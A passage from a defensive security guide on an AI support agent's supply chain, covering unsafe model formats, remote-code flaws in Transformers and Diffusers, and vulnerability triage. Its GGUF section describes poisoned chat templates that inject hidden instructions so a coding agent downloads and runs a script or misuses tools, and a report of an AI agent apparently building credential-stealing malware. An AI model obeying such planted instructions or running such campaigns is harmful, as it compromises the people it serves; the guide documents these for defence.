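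Many publishers leave the old pickle in place when they add a SafeTensors version. Repositories with both formats had 1.7 billion downloads a month in the 2025 count. New pickles also appear beside safe files. Kellas and colleagues found pickled training settings included with models fine-tuned from Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1. The shop should therefore download only the SafeTensors file and the configuration it needs, and set the loader to fail if the SafeTensors file is missing. Otherwise, the library might load the pickle with no visible change in how the agent works.

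If the publisher offers only a pickle, the shop can convert it to SafeTensors. Conversion requires loading the pickle first, which could run hidden code. If that code changed the weights, the SafeTensors file would preserve the changes. The shop should convert the file with the weights-only loader, in a temporary container without keys or network access.

Online conversion services also have to load files from strangers. In 2024, the security company HiddenLayer found that an attacker could take over Hugging Face's conversion service by submitting a malicious model. According to The Hacker News, the attacker could then alter other models submitted for conversion, or propose changes to any repository while posing as the service's bot. A repository owner might accept such a change because it seemed to come from a security tool.

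After converting the classifier, an engineer should compare the tensors in the two files and test the converted file on old emails. The SBOM should list the digests of both files, since the converted file's digest won't match any the publisher has released.

### Loading in an isolated process

PyTorch's security policy recommends running untrusted models in a sandbox, such as a container or virtual machine. For the support agent, this means running the classifier as a separate service, without keys or outgoing connections. A read-only file system prevents hidden code from changing the service's files, and limits on memory and processing time keep a model file from exhausting the machine.

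If the service sent its answers as pickles, malicious code hidden in them could run when the agent loaded them. The agent should therefore accept only the three expected labels, sent as plain text.

Isolation works even against attacks that no scanner or allowlist anticipates, but a flaw in the container software might let hidden code escape. PyTorch also advises against giving sensitive data to an untrusted model even in a sandbox, and customers' emails are sensitive. Without a network connection, the code has few ways to send those emails anywhere, so the remaining risk is fairly small as long as the restrictions hold, but one mistaken firewall rule could let the code send them out.

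### What the shop should choose

The shop should use the first option in this table that works for its classifier.

| Order | Choice | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The publisher's SafeTensors file | A smaller choice of models |
| 2 | A SafeTensors file that the shop converts itself | Conversion and testing for every new version |
| 3 | The pickle, with the weights-only loader in PyTorch 2.10.0 or later, in an isolated process | A separate service to run, and prompt PyTorch upgrades |
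| 4 | The same, with a few extra callables, or with PickleBall instead | All of the above, plus a review of each callable or upkeep of a policy |
| 5 | The pickle with no restrictions, in an isolated process | A separate service, and labels that the shop can't fully trust |

The first two options keep pickle out of production. Conversion takes more work than downloading a finished file, but the shop does it only once per version, while an isolated service needs maintenance for as long as it runs. The other three leave pickle in production, so the shop should isolate it even when the loader has no known flaw.

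The shop should consider a different model before settling for the last option. Many classifiers can sort emails by urgency, and the shop could train a small one on its own past emails and save it as SafeTensors. The last option makes more sense for a specialised model with no substitute, such as one that a research group published years ago and no longer maintains.

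## Code in model repositories outside pickle files

If the shop chooses the SafeTensors version of its email classifier, loading the weights won't run any code. But a model repository usually holds more than weights. It may include Python files, configuration that names the code to use, and templates that shape every prompt sent to a language model. Restrictions on pickle don't cover any of these.

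### Custom model code and trust_remote_code

Most models follow a standard design whose code is already in a library such as Hugging Face's Transformers, which loads and runs models. The model's configuration file only has to name the design and give settings such as the number of layers. A researcher who invents a new way of tracking word positions also has to publish Python code for it, or every user would have to write their own. The repository of the language model DeepSeek-R1 includes such code.

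*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) analysed around 45,000 repositories with custom code on five model hubs. That is a small minority, since Hugging Face alone hosted about 2.1 million models in January 2026. Even fewer models may need custom code, because the study selected repositories by a tag or typical file names.

Transformers is meant to run a repository's Python files only if the user sets the trust_remote_code option to True. PyTorch Hub, another of the five, has a similar option, trust_repo. Once the user agrees, the library downloads and imports the files, which run with all the permissions of the agent's process. After reading more than 600 developer discussions, Siddiq and colleagues concluded that many developers remain confused about what running such code implies.

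They describe three ways harmful code could reach someone who has turned the option on. An attacker can publish an altered copy of a good model, take over a trusted publisher's account, or tamper with the files on their way to the user. The last includes changing a copy in the local cache, so a cache folder that several programs share needs the same protection as the agent's own code.

A campaign that began in September 2026 relied on this option. In the Russian news report *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, Antipov (2026) writes that the security company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories from seven Hugging Face accounts. The repositories were disguised as small test versions of the language model Qwen2 and targeted owners of servers with graphics cards. The most popular one contained no model. Its script installed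 a hidden cryptocurrency miner, and some versions also opened a remote shell.

That repository had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, but nobody knows how many led to an infection. The attacker's main wallet had received only about $5,000. Antipov explains that Hugging Face's scanners missed the threat because they looked for known malware and dangerous file formats and didn't detect what the Python code did. A person who opened the repository might have spotted the threat without reading the code, because a model without weights is suspicious.

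A later version included a script that could escape a container and take over the host server. This is a reason for the shop to keep its container software up to date and to run the classifier's container without special privileges.

Malicious code in a repository can also run because a user starts it by hand. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter that became one of the most popular repositories on Hugging Face in May 2026 and passed 200,000 downloads before the site removed it. The repository included a Python file that, once the user ran it, fetched password-stealing software for Windows. A careful engineer might refuse to run the file, but a coding agent asked to "get this model working" could follow the instructions on the page.

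### Library flaws that bypass the option

Transformers turns trust_remote_code off by default, which should prevent a downloaded model from running its own code. In 2026, researchers found several ways to bypass this setting in Transformers and in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generation models. In these cases, the library runs the attacker's code without the user's consent.

Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* describes the best-documented case, CVE-2026-4372. The Transformers library can speed up some calculations with small packages, called kernels, that it downloads from Hugging Face. When it read a model's configuration file, it accepted values for internal settings that publishers were never supposed to control, including the one that selected the kernel. A malicious configuration file could make the library download and run an attacker's code while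 the model loaded normally, without a warning.

| Flaw | Library | Affected versions | Fixed in | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-4372 | Transformers | 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, with the optional kernels package | 5.3.0 | 7.8 |
| CVE-2026-44513 | Diffusers | All before 0.38.0 | 0.38.0 | High |
| CVE-2026-44827 | Diffusers | All before 0.38.0 | 0.38.0 | 8.8 |
| CVE-2026-45804 | Diffusers | All before 0.38.0 | 0.38.0 | 7.5 |

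The first row follows Pluto Security. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) instead lists every version of Transformers before 5.3.0, so a scanner that uses this record will also flag installations without the kernels package and releases that, according to Pluto Security, predate the vulnerable code. These false alarms are easy to resolve, because upgrading clears the alert whether or not the installation was vulnerable.

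Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions between the end of August 2025 and the fix in March 2026. The number of exposed computers was probably far lower, because the kernels package had only about 1.7 million downloads in that period and build servers often download the same package many times. Pluto Security argues that machines with kernels installed are the most valuable targets, which is plausible because they tend to have graphics cards and cloud credentials.

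People who rely on dependency scanners learned of the flaw late. Hugging Face released the fix on 4 March, within ten days of receiving the report, but the release notes mentioned only an unspecified "security vulnerability" in a list of routine changes. The CVE record was published 81 days later, on 24 May, and SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) covered Pluto Security's public report on 4 June. Meanwhile, an attacker could have read the code change, titled "Fix kernels security issue". Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

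The fix makes Transformers ignore two internal settings if they appear in a downloaded configuration file, and require trust_remote_code for any kernel from outside Hugging Face's official collection. Pluto Security objects that the first change is only a denylist. The second gives stronger protection because it would still require consent if an attacker found another way to name a kernel.

Another bypass soon became public. OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) describes a flaw in how Transformers 5.2.0 loads LightGlue, a model that matches points between images. The library overrode the user's choice, which let an attacker's repository run code.

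The security company Zafran published the three Diffusers flaws on 27 July 2026. The library is downloaded roughly seven million times a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*. OSV's *CVE-2026-44513* lists the versions affected by the first flaw. The second flaw let a Python file with a particular name get past the check, according to Action1's *CVE-2026-44827*.

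OSV's *CVE-2026-45804* describes a timing flaw in Diffusers, which checked a repository's files and later loaded them from a cache folder whose contents could have changed in between. An attacker couldn't time the change to affect every download, but some users of a popular repository would be affected, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2446*. Pinning downloads to one commit should make the attack much harder, because a commit's contents can't change on the hub.

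A dependency scanner can find all these flaws now that they have advisories. For a flaw that has no advisory yet, the shop depends on running the classifier in its isolated service, where the library can't fetch a stranger's package. The shop can also search its downloaded configuration files for the field `_attn_implementation_internal`, which Pluto Security considers a red flag in a file from the hub.

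### Chat templates and unused space in GGUF files

GGUF is a file format for language models that run locally in programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio. A provider runs the support agent's language model, but the shop might switch to a local one to save money or keep customers' emails in-house.

Every GGUF file contains a chat template, a small program in the template language Jinja. Before each reply, the runtime uses it to turn the conversation into the exact text the model reads. Programs like llama.cpp run templates in a restricted engine that can't reach the operating system. However, as Düzgün points out, a malicious template doesn't have to escape that engine, because it can add instructions to the conversation that the user won't see in the chat window. Models in SafeTensors or PyTorch format have the same kind of template in a separate file, so choosing another format doesn't remove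 the risk.

The second problem is specific to GGUF. The file's header gives the position of each tensor, and runtimes ignore any data after the last tensor. An attacker can store a whole program there without affecting the model, but a person or another program has to extract and run it.

Düzgün looked for both problems in the Malspark scan of 26 November 2026, which covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Of these, 226,310 contained GGUF files, with 2.56 petabytes of weights (Faisal, 2026, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*). The scan found five malicious models, or about 22 per million repositories with GGUF files. They had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. Two accounts had published them, and the two accounts' templates worked differently. The table's download counts come from ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face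 Hid a RAT* (2026).

| | Mir2k | timdedid |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 2 | 3 |
| Downloads | 1,946 | 482 |
| Effect of the template | The model begins every answer with a command | A false system instruction orders an agent to download and run a script |
| When it acts | On every message | When the user types "What is" |
| Who has to run something | The user | A coding agent with shell access |
| Program hidden in the file | A Windows remote access trojan | None reported |

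The Mir2k template works only if a user trusts the command it adds and runs it. The command would then extract the trojan from the model file and start it, giving the attacker control of the computer. In the support agent, the command would appear at the top of emails to customers, where it couldn't start the trojan because customers don't have the model file. Confused customers would soon tell the shop about it.

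The timdedid template is more dangerous for agents because the attacker doesn't have to fool a person. If a coding agent obeys the false instruction, it downloads and runs the script with its own shell tool. The support agent couldn't run that script if it had no shell. But Düzgün cites experiments by Fogel and colleagues (2026), on 18 models and four inference engines, in which poisoned templates also hijacked an agent's tool calls. An attacker could therefore write a template for an online shop that targets the refund tool instead.

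Checking a model only once can miss later changes, such as those in the Mir2k campaign. The account uploaded its two models on 22 and 24 November and changed their templates on 26 November. Copies from before that date contain the trojan but not the instruction to run it, so testing their answers would have found nothing wrong.

Hugging Face later disabled the five repositories. Faisal reported on 28 November that a copy of one model was still available on Ollama, another site for sharing models.

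Five is a minimum because the scan covered public repositories on one hub on one day, so it missed models that their owners had already deleted and templates that somebody changed afterwards. It also looked only for malicious GGUF models, so the result is weak evidence about Python files like those in the fake Qwen2 repositories. Reading 2.56 petabytes in a single day would require a connection of about 30 gigabytes per second, which suggests that the scan read only selected parts of each file. Such a scan can't detect a program hidden in the weights, as researchers demonstrated in a 2021 laboratory experiment called EvilModel. It may also miss a template with a subtle instruction, such as one to prefer a certain supplier, because the template may not look malicious.

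Ordinary antivirus software doesn't reliably detect malware hidden in model files. Düzgün found that it missed the compressed copy of the trojan in one of the Mir2k models, as did checks that read only the last few kilobytes of a file. The open-source tool gguf-radar, which Düzgün published with the results, compares a file's actual length with the length its header implies. It can also rebuild the file without the extra data and without changing the weights.

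### An AI agent that published malicious models

On 24 November 2026, JFrog published *The Agent That Robbed Itself*, which describes a malicious campaign that an AI agent apparently carried out on Hugging Face. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the findings. A new account uploaded what looked like a small version of Meta's Llama model. Its files contained a program that stole credentials, such as keys in a server's environment variables and access tokens for a Kubernetes cluster.

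The program ran fourteen seconds after the upload, on the machine that had made the upload. The agent was testing its own work, and the test sent the agent's secrets, including an API key, a database password and a list of its tasks, to Hugging Face. JFrog concluded from these, with high confidence, that the author was ARTEX, an AI agent for offensive security work, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The task list also included a phishing server. JFrog couldn't identify the person directing the agent.

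Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no real victims. Only two of the repositories posed as models. Nine were malformed tests of a loading function, and the other two were for stolen data.

The first fake model contained three attacks. Its configuration pointed to malicious Python files, which would run only with trust_remote_code turned on. It also included two malicious pickles, which PyTorch's weights-only loader blocks, and a template designed to escape the template engine. Transformers blocks the template attack by running templates in a sandbox, but some inference servers use plain Jinja without a sandbox. Organizations that run their own inference server should check whether it sandboxes templates.

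Five hours later, the account published a second model that contained only code, with no weights or pickle files. Hugging Face showed no warning for it. A scanner that looks for dangerous weight files would have had nothing to flag in this model or in the fake Qwen2 models.

The program uploaded its stolen data to a repository on Hugging Face, using the site's normal upload function. Many companies let their model servers contact Hugging Face to download models, so a firewall that blocks every other address would not have stopped the theft. ThreatRoundup recommends letting such servers read from the site but blocking uploads. The advice is also relevant to people who don't download models, since *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) describes a malicious npm package that kept stolen data in private Hugging Face datasets.

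### Checking the whole repository

Before the agent loads anything, the shop can list every file in the repository and ask what will act on it.

| Content | What acts on it | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Python files | The library, if trust_remote_code is on | Read them, or leave the option off |
| Other scripts | A person or a coding agent following the instructions | Don't run them outside an isolated container |
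| Configuration | The library, on every load | Look for references to Python files or other repositories |
| Chat template | The runtime, then the model | Compare it with the original publisher's |
| Data after the last tensor | Nothing, until a command extracts it | Compare the file's length with its header |

The shop should download the repository at a fixed commit, review that copy and load only that copy. This protects the shop if somebody later takes over the publisher's account or, as with Mir2k, changes the template after the upload. Fixing the commit doesn't remove anything harmful already in it. It also covers only one repository, and in the Transformers flaw the code came from a second one. Loading the approved copy without network access prevents such a download.

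If the classifier needs custom code, an engineer has to read it. Bandit, CodeQL and Semgrep, which Siddiq and colleagues used, search source code for insecure patterns and can help the engineer find the lines that start programs or open connections. Siddiq and colleagues also traced which files can run during loading, which lets the engineer skip old scripts that nothing uses. For a job as common as sorting emails, a model that needs no custom code is probably the simplest choice.

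Templates are short enough to compare line by line. The five malicious GGUF models came from accounts that offered "uncensored" models, and people who modify or convert a model often republish it under their own names. The shop should compare the template with the one in the repository of the company that trained the original model. A difference may be a legitimate correction, but whoever approves it should be able to explain what each changed line does. The shop should record the approved template's digest in the AI-BOM beside the model's.

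These comparisons don't help if the original publisher's template is malicious or the reviewer misses a line, so the agent's permissions still matter. The support agent doesn't need a shell, so the shop can remove the agent's shell access. A coding agent does need a shell, but it can work in a temporary container without keys, and a person can approve any command that downloads and runs a program. The approval request has to show the full command, because the person won't have seen the instruction that led to it.

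## From a finding to a confirmed fix

After a scanner reports a finding, somebody has to decide what it means for the support agent, change the agent, and check that the change reached production. IBM, which runs a clearinghouse for flaws in open-source software, warned in its October 2026 report that "finding a vulnerability is only the start" (summarized in Geller, 2026, *Open-source security rests on understanding risks, scaling fixes*).

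### The states of one finding

Suppose a new advisory covers every version of the gateway's HTTP library below 1.6.0, and the shop's SBOM lists 1.4.0. The flaw can leak a key when a web server redirects the library to another address. The agent uses the library to call its model providers and to open the parcel-tracking links that customers send. The finding then passes through six states.

| State | What has happened | What the shop records |
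|---|---|---|
| New | The scanner matched the library to the advisory | CVE, package, version, image digest, time |
| Triaged | A person checked the match and judged the risk | Priority, reason, deadline |
| Assigned | One engineer took responsibility | The engineer's name |
| Fixed in source | The engineer changed the lockfile to 1.6.0, and the tests passed | The merged change |
| Deployed | New containers started from a new image | The new digest and the start times |
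| Confirmed | A scan of the running software found 1.6.0 and no copy of 1.4.0 | The scan result and the new SBOM |

Many issue trackers close a ticket automatically when a developer merges the change, but the customers' emails still pass through version 1.4.0 until the deployment. The order-database server has its own copy of the library, so it needs its own finding. Otherwise the engineer who fixes the gateway will close the ticket for both.

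A fixed vulnerability can also return. If the new release breaks refunds and the shop rolls back to yesterday's image, version 1.4.0 comes back too. The next inventory should reopen the old finding, so that whoever picks it up can see why the earlier fix failed.

Some findings end in a decision to accept the risk. The record then needs the name of the person who decided, the reason, and a review date.

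### Evidence that closes a finding

The shop can close the finding when four things are true:

1. Every running copy of the agent started from the new image's digest.
2. A scan of that digest, using advisory data that includes the new advisory, doesn't report the CVE.
3. An inventory of the running containers lists version 1.6.0 of the library and no other version.
4. The signed SBOM for the digest also lists 1.6.0.

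The third condition is needed because the upgrade could move the library's files to a place where the scanner doesn't look, and the CVE would then disappear from the report even if the flaw remained. Seeing 1.6.0 in the inventory shows that the scanner can still recognize the package. The inventory also covers copies that a launcher downloaded after the container started.

For a malicious package the shop needs further evidence, namely that it has replaced every key the package could have read.

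### More disclosures and faster attacks

No team can take every finding through these states at once. According to Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November. The tracking site CVE.ICU listed 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. In September, experts still expected about 96,000 for the whole year.

VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the surge in reported flaws to people searching code with AI. Another contributor, according to Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks exploitation, is that more organizations can now issue CVE identifiers, so more flaws get one.

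Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, and that Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in those eight months, against 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). At that pace, the year's total would be about 210, two-thirds more than in 2025. Google also found that the flaws AI discovers are more likely to let an attacker run code remotely (Kovacs, 2026, *Google*).

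Attackers exploit a small share of disclosed flaws, which VulnCheck puts at a steady 1.4%. That would be about three in a report of 200 findings. Zero Day Clock does not calculate such a ratio because the number of CVEs depends partly on who may file them. The 1.4% figure is still useful as a rough guide to how much of a scanner's report can wait.

There is less time to fix the few dangerous flaws. VulnCheck's median time from a CVE's publication to its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Heaton (2026), in *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it*, cites a much shorter median of under two days from the security company Checkmarx. The two companies must be counting different flaws or measuring from different starting points, so neither median is a safe basis for a deadline.

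Google saw one group of attackers exploit CVE-2026-1731, a flaw in BeyondTrust's software, within four days of its disclosure. Five more groups had started exploiting it by the seventh day. An AI agent working on the defenders' side had found the flaw.

Google suspects that attackers use AI to compare a program's old and new versions and work out what a fix repaired. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that by November Google had found an AI framework built for this purpose. A published fix therefore also helps attackers, especially against teams that are slow to install it.

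### Ranking findings

The usual starting point is the CVSS severity score. The base score that most scanners show assumes a typical installation. It doesn't account for whether anyone is attacking the flaw or what an organization's copy of the package can access.

EPSS, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given CVE anywhere on the internet in the next 30 days. FIRST, an association of incident-response teams, updates the estimates daily. Because the estimate covers the whole internet, a score of 35% doesn't mean the shop itself has a 35% chance of an attack.

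CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV) lists vulnerabilities that attackers have already exploited. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions by 27 November, up from 224 by the same time in 2025. A listing is strong evidence that a vulnerability is dangerous, but little can be inferred about safety when one is missing. VulnCheck's own catalogue had 1,363 entries for 2026 by mid-November, about four times as many as KEV.

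None of these sources covers the support agent, so the shop has to add whether an attacker can reach the flawed code and what the process that runs it is allowed to do. Adding this information reverses the ranking of the following two findings, whose scores are invented.

| | Image-decoding library | HTTP library |
|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | The classifier's isolated service | The agent's main process |
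| CVSS | 9.8 (critical) | 6.5 (medium) |
| EPSS | 0.2% | 35% |
| In CISA's catalogue | No | Yes |
| Can a stranger reach the flaw? | Probably not, because the service receives only text | Yes, through a tracking link |
| What the process can do | Return one of three labels | Read orders, issue refunds, use the model providers' keys |
| Rank by CVSS alone | 1 | 2 |
| Rank with context | 2 | 1 |

The shop could be wrong about one of these rows without changing the result. If an attacker found a way to send an image to the classifier, they would control a container with no keys and no outgoing connections. For an agent, permissions are probably the most dependable context row, because the shop sets them itself. Reachability is harder to establish when a language model decides which tool to call.

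### CISA's deadlines

US federal agencies now have to rank flaws in a similar way. Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which CISA (2026) issued on 10 June, tells them to fix high-risk vulnerabilities quickly and to defer lower-risk ones. It asks four questions:

- Can the public reach the affected system?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate the attack?
- Would a successful attack give partial or full control?

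陳 (2026), in *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*, lists the resulting deadlines as three days, 14 days, 60 days, or the next system upgrade. The three-day limit, which includes weekends, covers flaws in public systems that attackers already exploit, if they can automate the attack or gain full control. Agencies that can't patch the software in time can meet the limit by disabling it or taking it off the internet. In the worst cases, they also have to check whether somebody has already broken in.

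These deadlines don't bind the shop, but a company that sells cloud services to the US government faces matching rules. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves such services, makes its version mandatory by 7 December 2026. The limits can be short in practice, as they were for the October flaws in the programming language PHP. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the Thursday deadline on a Tuesday, when the extent of successful attacks was still unclear.

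For flaws that an attacker can trigger through content, the shop should treat the support agent as a public system. The agent may have no open port, so a network scan would classify it as internal, but anyone can send it an email, and it will read the text and perhaps open a link in it. The HTTP library would then fall under the three-day limit if an attacker could send such links automatically, which is easy by email.

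### VEX statements

Some findings need no fix because the product doesn't use the flawed code. *Execution-Bound Advisory Automation for Agentic AI* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that attackers can't exploit about 95% of the vulnerabilities in the components an SBOM lists. If each customer had to check this separately, thousands of engineers would repeat the same work. A supplier can instead publish a VEX statement, which gives one of four statuses for a vulnerability in a particular product.

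| Status | Meaning | Example from the gateway's maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Not affected | The flaw can't harm this product | "The gateway never follows redirects" |
| Affected | It can, and users should act | "Upgrade, or turn redirects off" |
| Fixed | This version contains the fix | "Release 2.3 includes version 1.6.0 of the library" |
| Under investigation | The supplier doesn't know yet | "We will update this statement on Friday" |

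A scanner that reads VEX can hide findings that a VEX statement marks as "not affected". This saves a great deal of work if the statement is true, but a false statement hides a real vulnerability from every later scan. If the statement came from a supplier, the finding disappears for every customer that trusts that supplier. The mistake may go unnoticed until somebody exploits the vulnerability.

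VEX guidance therefore calls for a reason and defines five standard ones. Two are that the component isn't in the product and that the flawed code has been left out of it. An engineer can check both against the files in the image, and they stay true as long as the digest stays the same. The other three are that the code never runs, that an attacker can't control it, and that an existing protection blocks the attack. These depend on how people use the product. The gateway's maintainers may be right that their program never follows redirects, but the shop's tracking-link tool calls the same library and does follow them.

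When the shop writes such a statement itself, it should tie the statement to the image digest, the agent's list of tools and the network rules. If any of these changes, the finding should return to triage. If the statement relies on the agent never calling a certain tool, a change to the prompt should also return the finding to triage.

### A test of automatic VEX statements

Radanliev and colleagues built a framework that writes these statements automatically. It publishes them in CSAF, the Common Security Advisory Framework, a standard machine-readable format for advisories. The framework calls a vulnerability "affected" only if three conditions hold:

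*affected = component present AND code activated AND attack feasible*

The SBOM and AI-BOM show whether the component is present. Monitoring programs that run alongside the agent record library loads, system calls, outgoing connections and tool calls, which shows what the agent activated. Network and permission rules determine whether an attack is feasible. For example, the framework classifies a flaw in an HTTP library as "not affected" if the network rules block all outgoing connections, and as "affected" if monitoring shows the same agent contacting outside servers.

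The researchers tested the framework on about 10,000 component entries, 62% from real container images and public SBOMs and 38% from artificial dependency graphs. These gave 6,120 cases to classify, of which 41% counted as affected. The table compares the framework's results with those from only matching the SBOM against advisories. Precision and recall measure how well the "affected" verdicts matched the researchers' labels.

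| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 (combined score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBOM matching | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Framework | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

The framework also cut false positives by 37% in medium-sized systems and 42% in large ones. Monitoring slowed the agents by 8.4% on average. In a test of 100 runs under identical conditions, every run produced the same statements.

These results look better than they are because the labels came from the framework's own rules. The score of 0.96 shows that a machine-learning classifier can learn those rules, but not that they are correct. Radanliev and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that no independent set of correct answers exists for AI systems. The baseline is also puzzling. A matcher that flagged all 6,120 cases would have a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.41, so the researchers must have compared the framework with something more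 selective than plain matching.

A panel of 12 specialists provided a partial outside check. They reviewed 250 statements and agreed closely with one another. They judged the high-priority findings more useful to act on than the low-priority ones in 86% of sampled cases. Some of the specialists came from Oxford and Cisco, where two of the paper's authors work.

Even when measured against its own labels, the framework missed 8% of the affected cases. The test had about 2,500 such cases, so the framework wrongly marked roughly 200 as "not affected", and each of those verdicts would have hidden a finding.

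The treatment of missing evidence is a more serious weakness. When the researchers deleted 10% to 30% of the monitoring data, the rules leaned towards "not affected". The paper calls this a "reliable safety floor", but it is unsafe for a defender, because a crashed monitoring program would make the support agent look more secure. The paper also acknowledges that code which stayed idle during a run may still be exploitable, and an attacker may send a kind of email that no customer sent during the test. The shop could use the same three conditions but record missing evidence as "under investigation", a status the framework doesn't use.

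Adding models, prompts and tools to the inventory and watching how the agent used them changed the verdict in 31% of the AI-specific cases. In 11% of the test systems, a vulnerable package was present but no active prompt led to it. That justifies ranking the finding lower but not closing it, since the next edit to a prompt could make the package reachable.

### How long the agent stays exposed

The total delay includes waiting time as well as work. Suppose the advisory for the HTTP library appears a day after the flaw becomes public, triage takes two days, the fix takes three and deployment takes one. The shop scans once a week. The advisory can appear at any point between scans, so the next scan comes zero to seven days later, or 3.5 on average.

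*exposure = 1 + 3.5 + 2 + 3 + 1 = 10.5 days*

The shop doesn't know that the exposure has ended until another scan confirms it, which takes 3.5 more days on average. (If the work always took exactly six days, the next weekly scan would follow a day after deployment. Real times vary, so the average is the fairer assumption.)

The shop can remove both waits. It can store the SBOM of every running image and match them all against the advisories whenever those change, which takes seconds because nobody has to unpack an image. It can also scan at each deployment.

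| | Weekly scan | Daily scan | Matching on every change, scanning at deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory appears | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait for a scan | 3.5 | 0.5 | about 0 |
| Triage, fix and deployment | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Exposure ends (day)** | **10.5** | **7.5** | **7** |
| Wait for confirmation | 3.5 | 0.5 | about 0 |
| **Confirmed (day)** | **14** | **8** | **7** |

A daily scan provides most of the benefit and may be simpler to set up. Matching stored SBOMs also works only if they are accurate, so the shop still has to compare them with what is running.

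After that, nearly all the delay is human work, and these working times are optimistic. Heaton, citing reporting on Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches, says that organizations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue in the previous year, and that the median time to patch rose from 32 to 43 days.

Seven days would also have been too slow for the BeyondTrust flaw, which attackers exploited by the fourth day. For a flaw that serious, the shop should reduce the danger on the first day, for example by turning off the tracking-link tool, and then upgrade at a normal pace. The temporary measure ends the exposure, but the finding stays open until a scan confirms the fix.

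### Automatic updates and AI-written patches

Update bots such as GitHub's Dependabot speed up the fix itself. When an advisory matches a project's lockfile, the bot opens a pull request, a proposed change that a developer can review and merge. *On the Use of Dependabot Security Pull Requests* (Alfadel, Costa and colleagues, 2021) studied 2,904 JavaScript projects, whose developers merged 65% of these requests, often within a day. Most of the others went unmerged because somebody had already changed the same dependency, and few were rejected because the bot had made a mistake.

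A merged update can still break the agent. In *Can We Trust Tests To Automate Dependency Updates?*, Hejderup and Gousios (2022) planted simple faults in the dependencies of Java projects and ran the projects' own tests. The tests caught 47% of the faults in direct dependencies and 35% in indirect ones. The HTTP library is an indirect dependency, so passing tests would be fairly weak evidence that version 1.6.0 behaves the same.

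Agents also need tests of which tools the model chooses. An upgrade to the agent framework may change how it presents tools to the model, and the model may then choose a different one even though every function still works. The shop can keep a few hundred old emails with the correct action for each, and run the agent on them with copies of its systems before every release. It can then let the bot merge small security updates that pass, and send larger ones to an engineer. But installing every update within minutes of its release would be a mistake, because the update itself may be malicious.

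AI can also write the patch. In August 2025, automated systems from seven teams competed in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA organized. They found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in open-source programs and patched 43 of them. Models have improved greatly since then, so the success rate is probably higher now. But the contest had tests to check whether a patch worked, whereas a team with an ordinary finding often has no program that triggers the flaw.

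Some advisories are fabricated, as happened with SQLite, so the shop should require a repair agent to reproduce a flaw before patching it. After the patch, the same attack should fail and the normal tests should pass. The agent needs permission to propose changes, but not to merge them or access production keys.

The HTTP library's maintainers have already written the fix, so a second patch by an AI would only create a private version to maintain. AI is more useful for the work that the upgrade requires, such as adapting the agent's code if version 1.6.0 has renamed a function.

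### When no fix exists

Teams will probably see more flaws become public before anyone has fixed them. Many container images include curl, a program and library for transferring data. Since 26 October 2026, the curl project has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public issues. According to Cornelißen, curl's maintainer Daniel Stenberg attributed the change to a flood of reports, many from researchers using AI tools. More than 90% of the reports in recent years fell below high severity. Public reports let more people help with fixes, but attackers can read them too.

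Without a fixed version, the shop has several options:

- **Stop using the flawed feature.** For the langchain-core flaw, this could mean switching to the safe version of the streaming interface.
- **Limit what an attacker can do.** The shop can block outgoing connections, take away a tool, lower the refund limit or require a person to approve refunds.
- **Replace the component.** This is usually the right choice if the maintainers have abandoned it.
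- **Patch a private copy.** The shop then has to carry the patch into every later release until the maintainers fix the flaw themselves.

After a private patch, a scanner will also keep reporting the flaw if the patched copy is still labeled version 1.4.0, so the shop needs a VEX statement with the status "fixed", tied to the digest of the patched file. Editing the version number in the SBOM would be a simpler way to remove the CVE from the report, but the SBOM would then describe software that doesn't exist.

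The finding stays open while any temporary measure is in place. The shop should set a date to review it and test that the measure works, for instance by checking from inside the container that a blocked connection fails. When the maintainers release a fix, the advisory will change, and the engineer should see from the next match that an upgrade is available.

### Duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

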